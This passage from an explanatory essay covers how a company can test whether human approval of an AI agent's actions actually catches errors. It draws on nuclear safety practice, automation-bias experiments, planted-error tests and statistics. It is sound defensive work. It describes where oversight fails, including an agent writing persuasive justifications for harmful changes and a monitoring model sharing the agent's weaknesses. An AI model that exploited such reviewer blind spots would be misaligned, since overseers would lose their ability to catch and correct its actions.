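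Another AI model could monitor the agent and flag actions that looked harmful. It might detect that a file contained passwords, which a simple count would not reveal. But it would lack the simplicity that makes a reactor's protection system easy to test. It might also share the agent's weaknesses, particularly if both used the same underlying model. In its 2026 draft, ONR warns that duplicate equipment offers no protection against errors built into every copy, and asks for diversity instead. A monitoring model would be a useful addition to fixed limits, but the company couldn't rely on it as much as on a tested limit on deletions.

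Where the company can't measure a harm in time, it has to prevent the agent from causing it. It could remove the agent's access to passwords, or require approval for each use if a delay would do no damage. The bank could test its scoring system on past applications before using it on new ones. ONR similarly says that if a company can't show that operators will act as it claims in a severe accident, it should change the plant, or how it runs the plant, so that safety no longer depends on that claim.

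## Testing whether human approval catches errors

An engineer with plenty of time can still approve a bad action. Before a company counts approval as a safeguard, it needs evidence that its reviewers notice and reject the agent's mistakes. The most direct way to get it is to plant known errors among the agent's proposals and count how many the reviewers approve.

### What a reviewer needs

ONR's conditions for relying on a reactor operator are enough time, adequate information, suitable training, and written procedures that people follow. The same conditions suit an engineer who approves an AI agent's actions.

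Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, approach the question from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can really change what the system does, or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response.
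- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or badly bored may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The table turns ONR's conditions into tests for an engineer who approves firewall changes, and matches each to the conditions it bears on most.

| ONR's condition | Test at the payment company | Related conditions |
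|---|---|---|
| Sufficient time | Send requests at the rate of a busy night and see whether the engineer misses more errors | Causal power, epistemic access |
| Adequate information | Plant a harmful change and ask the engineer to explain, from the normal screen, what is wrong with it | Epistemic access |
| Written procedures | Check the phone records to see whether the engineer called the partner bank, as the procedure requires | Epistemic access, self-control |
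| Suitable training | Plant kinds of error that the training didn't cover | All four |

ONR's conditions don't cover motives, though its wider guidance covers boredom and misplaced trust. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to correct unfair recommendations but also invite only the candidates who look best. The payment company would create a similar conflict if it paid engineers a bonus for quick releases and also asked them to refuse risky ones. Making engineers answer for their decisions may not help, because if they have to file a report whenever they overrule the agent, some will approve a doubtful action to avoid the paperwork.

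The company should also test whether a refusal blocks a change, by having an engineer refuse one and then checking that the firewall stays the same. A fault in the approval software could let refused changes through without anyone noticing.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An engineer who had only a vague summary and ten seconds to read it would therefore bear little responsibility for a missed error, regardless of the company's records. People seem to notice when they lack knowledge or causal power. In a drone oversight experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

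The four conditions help explain why a reviewer fails, but they don't establish how often. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because different systems need different amounts of knowledge and power. An engineer might seem to meet all four conditions and still miss a quarter of the bad firewall changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. It instead judges oversight by how much the oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which the company can measure.

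### What experiments have found

Lawmakers have mostly required human oversight without measuring it. Sterz and colleagues report that Ben Green, a critic of these rules, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they called for limits on fully automated decisions and emphasised human discretion. But Green and other critics see little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on it.

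One of the largest experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, deciding whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

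The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 had no AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

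The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. They had been warned and could overrule the system, but its bias still affected their choices.

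Yet even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either system. A reviewer can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias, so the company can't assume that an engineer who often disagrees with the agent is catching its mistakes.

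The participants' incentives limit what the experiment shows about human approval. The professionals earned money by picking applicants who performed well, and nobody paid them to correct discrimination. In the researchers' own checks, the generic system was also more accurate than the fair one, at about 91% against 85%. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that overseers won't remove a bias their employer rewards, but weaker evidence about an engineer whose only job is to find dangerous firewall changes. The EU Policy Lab (2025) still reasonably concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

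HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. They chose first without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, and their choices mirrored the bias. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, and a company can test its own reviewers the same way.

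Sterz and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed, and cite cases in which operators did spot the errors of automated systems. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them find such errors later. In some tasks, people also made more accurate decisions when a system gave them a short list of options that very probably contained the right answer.

### Why good systems are hard to check

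Automation bias becomes more likely when a system works well. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere if a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Suppose an engineer reviews 20 requests a day. If one request in 100 is wrong, the engineer will see an error about once a week. If a better model reduces the rate to one in 10,000, the engineer will see one about every two years and may have forgotten what errors look like. The company still gains from the better model, because there are far fewer errors to catch. But it can't assume the engineer will keep catching the same share of them.

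Checking everything may also be a poor use of a reviewer's time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade too generously. The workshops were about designing a better interface, so they don't establish which approach catches the most errors.

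The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. An engineer who reads "block this address: likely attack" will tend to notice evidence of an attack. The company could show the traffic records first, ask the engineer for a judgment, and only then reveal the agent's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters this anchoring effect, although people like the system less. Asking for a judgment first would also slow each review, so the company might do it only for the most dangerous actions.

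### How many errors get through

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are wrong. If an engineer misses 10% of wrong actions, one gets through on average. This assumes a fixed miss rate, but the engineer might be much more likely to miss an error that comes with a confident explanation from the agent.

Nuclear analysts face a similar problem when one operator's mistake makes another's more likely. The standard US source on the subject is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), first issued as a draft in 1980. It defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Each level has an equation for the chance that the later action fails if the earlier one has failed.

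Let N be the chance that the later person would fail when working independently. With zero dependence, the chance stays at N. With complete dependence it is 1, so the later person always repeats the failure. With high dependence it is:

(1 + N) ÷ 2

If N is 10%, the result is 55%. Five or six of the agent's ten wrong actions would then get through instead of one.

Under high dependence, the miss rate can't fall below 50%, however skilled the reviewer is. If training reduced N from 10% to 1%, the miss rate would fall only from 55% to 50.5%. The company would gain much more by making the check independent, for example by giving the engineer the original traffic records and a way to contact the partner bank.

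The same arithmetic applies to a second reviewer. If two engineers each miss 10% of errors and work independently, both will miss only 1%. If the second can see the first's approval and depends heavily on it, the second would miss 55% of the errors the first missed, so 5.5% of all errors would get past both. A rule requiring two people to confirm a decision should therefore also require them to work separately.

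Applying the equation to a person who checks an AI system is only an analogy, because the handbook deals with dependence between human actions. The engineer may do better than predicted by the equation if the agent makes mistakes that are obvious to a person, such as blocking the company's own office, but may do worse if the agent writes a persuasive justification for a bad change. The equation is open to question even for people. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park criticise how the handbook's degrees of dependence were set. The company can use the 10% and 55% figures to see how much dependence could matter, but it has to measure its own engineers' miss rate.

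### Why the approval rate isn't enough

The share of actions that reviewers approve is easy for a company to count, but it is a poor measure of whether they catch errors. The table shows what would happen with the same 1,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the wrong actions | 99.0% | 0 |
| Misses 10% of errors and refuses nothing else | 99.1% | 1 |
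| Misses 55% of errors and refuses nothing else | 99.6% | 5 or 6 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses ten actions at random | 99.0% | Nearly 10 |

The approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who refuses at random can have the same rate as one who makes no mistakes. A very high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most of a reliable agent's proposals should be approved.

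Changes in the approval rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If an engineer approves 90% of requests in the first month and 99% in the sixth, the agent may have improved, the engineer may have learned which requests need attention, or the engineer may have stopped reading them. The company could test whether the engineer still catches errors by planting the same kinds in both months. If the engineer catches as many in the sixth month as in the first, the higher approval rate is probably harmless.

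Experienced users may also replace approval with monitoring, letting an agent act alone and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Their approval rate then no longer describes how they supervise the agent. To test their monitoring, the company would have to plant errors in the running work and measure how many the users stop before any damage occurs.

### Planting errors

The payment company would test its engineers by mixing harmful proposals with the agent's genuine ones. A planted firewall change might open a database to the internet, or block an address that a partner bank needs. The approval software must prevent these changes from taking effect even if an engineer approves them. The Spanish supervisor's suggested "forced error" mode uses the same idea.

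The company should decide beforehand what miss rate it can accept. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 firewall changes a year, 10 of them harmful, and the company can tolerate one harmful change a year. Its engineers can then miss at most 10% of the harmful changes.

An engineer who misses 10% of errors has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n planted errors in a row. That chance is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. Catching all 29 therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, because an engineer with a miss rate of 10% or more would do so less than 5% of the time. Catching ten out of ten is much weaker evidence, since an engineer who misses 10% of errors would do that about 35% of the time.

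A stricter target or a single miss requires a larger test:

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed if the engineer catches all of them | Planted errors needed if the engineer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Before the test starts, the company must choose how many errors to include and how many misses to allow. If it kept adding errors until the result looked good, the 95% figure would no longer be accurate.

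Many good engineers will also fail a test that requires them to catch all 29 errors. Someone who misses 5% of errors has only a 23% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few misses distinguishes better between good and bad reviewers, but it takes longer.

These calculations assume that the planted errors resemble real ones and that each tests the engineer separately. Catching twenty-nine versions of the same mistake would show only that the engineer can spot that mistake. Errors that testers invent may be easier to recognise than those an agent makes. The company could collect real mistakes from earlier models and from trials on a copy of its servers, change the details, and plant those.

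The payment company would need a separate set of planted errors for each kind of action, because an engineer who is good at judging firewall changes may be bad at judging which records to erase. It requires approval for four kinds of action, so it would need at least 116 planted errors in total. If it pools the results of several engineers, it also has to look at each person's misses, since a good average could hide one engineer who approves everything.

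Reviewers could catch every error by refusing every request, so the company must count wrong refusals too. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence of a problem among ordinary activity. Suppose one engineer refuses 90% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones, while another refuses 98% of harmful actions and 30% of good ones. Signal detection theory measures how well each tells them apart:

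d′ = z(share of harmful actions refused) − z(share of good actions refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The more cautious engineer scores about 2.6 and the other about 2.9. The cautious engineer catches more errors only by refusing far more actions overall, including about 300 good actions in every 1,000. That might be acceptable for permanent erasure, where a wrong refusal means storing the data for another day, but not for urgent repairs.

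The third measure is time. The company should record how long each review takes and how long requests wait, since an engineer who catches every error by spending an hour on each request would soon have an unmanageable queue.

### Testing the whole arrangement

Testing one engineer at a quiet desk leaves out much of what could go wrong. The company also needs a joint trial like the one ONR expects for a new reactor control room. That trial, called integrated system validation, is the last stage in a series of tests.

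The payment company could run such a trial on a copy of its servers, using the real approval screens and the engineers normally on duty. The trial might include a quiet night with one harmful request at 4 a.m., a daily settlement, and an attack that produces 40 requests at once. Someone would play the partner bank and sometimes leave the phone unanswered. For each situation, the company would record missed errors, wrong refusals, the time taken, and whether each refusal stopped the action.

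The trial should pay special attention to moments when the form of human involvement changes. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) examined whether US nuclear guidance was adequate for reviewing automation that changes its role during operation. It found the guidance sufficient for general validation, but not for reviewing the conditions that trigger a change. The server agent restarts web servers without approval until settlement begins and needs approval after that, so the trial should include restarts just before and just after settlement begins.

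The company also needs to measure how much approval adds to the agent's technical limits. If those limits already block nine of the ten harmful changes and an engineer catches the tenth, approval has stopped only one. The company could run the same tasks with the agent and its limits alone, with an engineer also approving each action, and with an engineer working without the agent. It would then know whether approval improves the results enough to justify the delay.

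Planting errors more often makes the test shorter but less realistic. If only 1% of requests are harmful, as in real work, an engineer has to review 2,900 requests to encounter 29 errors. At three minutes each, that takes 145 hours. If 10% are harmful, the same test takes 14.5 hours, but engineers will probably check more carefully than usual when one request in ten is harmful. The company could use the shorter test to choose between designs for the approval screen, and spread the longer one over several weeks of ordinary work.

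### Monitoring after deployment

Spreading planted errors through ordinary work also lets the company keep testing after the agent is in use. Engineers should know that the company does this, but not when. The company should tell them soon after each planted error whether they caught it, so that they get regular practice even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. In Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

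Auditing past approvals is a much less sensitive test than planting errors. If 1,000 requests included 10 errors, a good reviewer would approve one of the errors and a poor reviewer would approve five or six. An auditor who examined 100 randomly chosen approvals would usually find no errors in either case. The company should still audit approvals, because an auditor might find a kind of error that nobody had thought to plant.

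Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, the engineer approves or refuses individual actions. In the systemic layer, someone else looks for patterns over weeks and can change the agent, the screen or the engineers' workload. In the compliance layer, an officer checks that the company meets its legal and contractual duties. At a bank, someone in the systemic layer might notice that loan officers rarely overrule the scoring system for one group of applicants, a pattern that no loan officer would see from individual files.

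Adding layers of oversight doesn't necessarily improve it. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find unclear duties, but they tested whether it was practical, not whether the overseers caught more errors.

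The company should repeat the full test when it changes the model, the approval screen or the procedures, and test new engineers before they approve anything dangerous. Between full tests, it could act when the number of missed errors reaches a set threshold. If engineers miss three of the next 20 planted errors, for example, the company might stop the agent from proposing firewall changes until it finds out why they missed them.

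### Checklists and the cost of testing

A checklist takes much less work than testing, but a company can satisfy one without reducing much risk. An auditor can confirm in a morning that a stop button exists, that the engineers attended a course, and that somebody told them about automation bias.

Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that testing is expensive. A company needs people who can design experiments and interpret the results, and findings from one setting may not apply in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, and reliable general conclusions may require many studies. A small business without a compliance department might give up on a useful AI system because it couldn't tell whether its oversight was legal.

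The payment company can spare the engineers' time for this test. If 10% of test requests are harmful, 116 planted errors require 1,160 requests. At three minutes each, these would take 58 hours to review, only slightly more than the 50 hours needed for 1,000 real requests. Preparing realistic errors would take longer, though the company could reuse some of them with other engineers.

Testing is harder to defend when a decision has no agreed right answer. A tester can plant a loan application in which the system has misread the income, and any competent officer should notice. But people disagree about whether a system is fair, and it can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The bank could plant factual errors and measure differences between groups of applicants, but someone with the authority to choose a definition of fairness would have to choose one first.

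Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, adding a test where a checklist leaves doubt. In keeping with ONR's approach to risk, the payment company could use a checklist alone for low-risk approvals, and also test approvals of firewall changes and permanent erasure with planted errors. It should complete the checklist before any test, because measuring how well engineers refuse bad changes is pointless if the "refuse" button doesn't work.

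Without testable standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterward as the best possible. Writing down a target before the test, such as a miss rate below 10%, makes this much harder.

### When the check fails

If engineers miss too many errors, the company should find out why before it changes anything. Gaube and colleagues list conditions the company can check. The engineer must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to intervene, and the intervention must be practical at that moment.

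Each cause calls for a different redesign. If the screen doesn't show that an address belongs to a partner bank, the company should add that information. If engineers overlook a warning among 30 others, the company should remove some of the others. If they see the problem but approve anyway because a refusal would delay a release, the company has to change the incentive, and more training would waste money. It should then test again with new errors, since the engineers will remember the old ones.

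Giving the check to a program or a specialist may work better. A program can compare a record's age with the legal retention period more reliably than a tired engineer can, and a security specialist may judge firewall changes better than a general engineer. The company has to test the new arrangement too, because a specialist can also become too trusting of the AI.

If neither remedy works, the company should not assign the function to the agent. Engineers could keep making firewall changes themselves, perhaps with the agent pointing out possible mistakes. Where a law requires a person's approval, as for remote biometric identification in the EU, a failed test doesn't remove the requirement. The company would have to improve the check or stop using the system for that purpose.

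An engineer who misses 55% of errors still catches 45%, so the company can keep a poor check as an extra precaution. But it shouldn't give the agent any power that would be unsafe without the check. For example, if the engineer would approve half of all wrong erasures, the agent should have access only to records that the company can restore from a backup.
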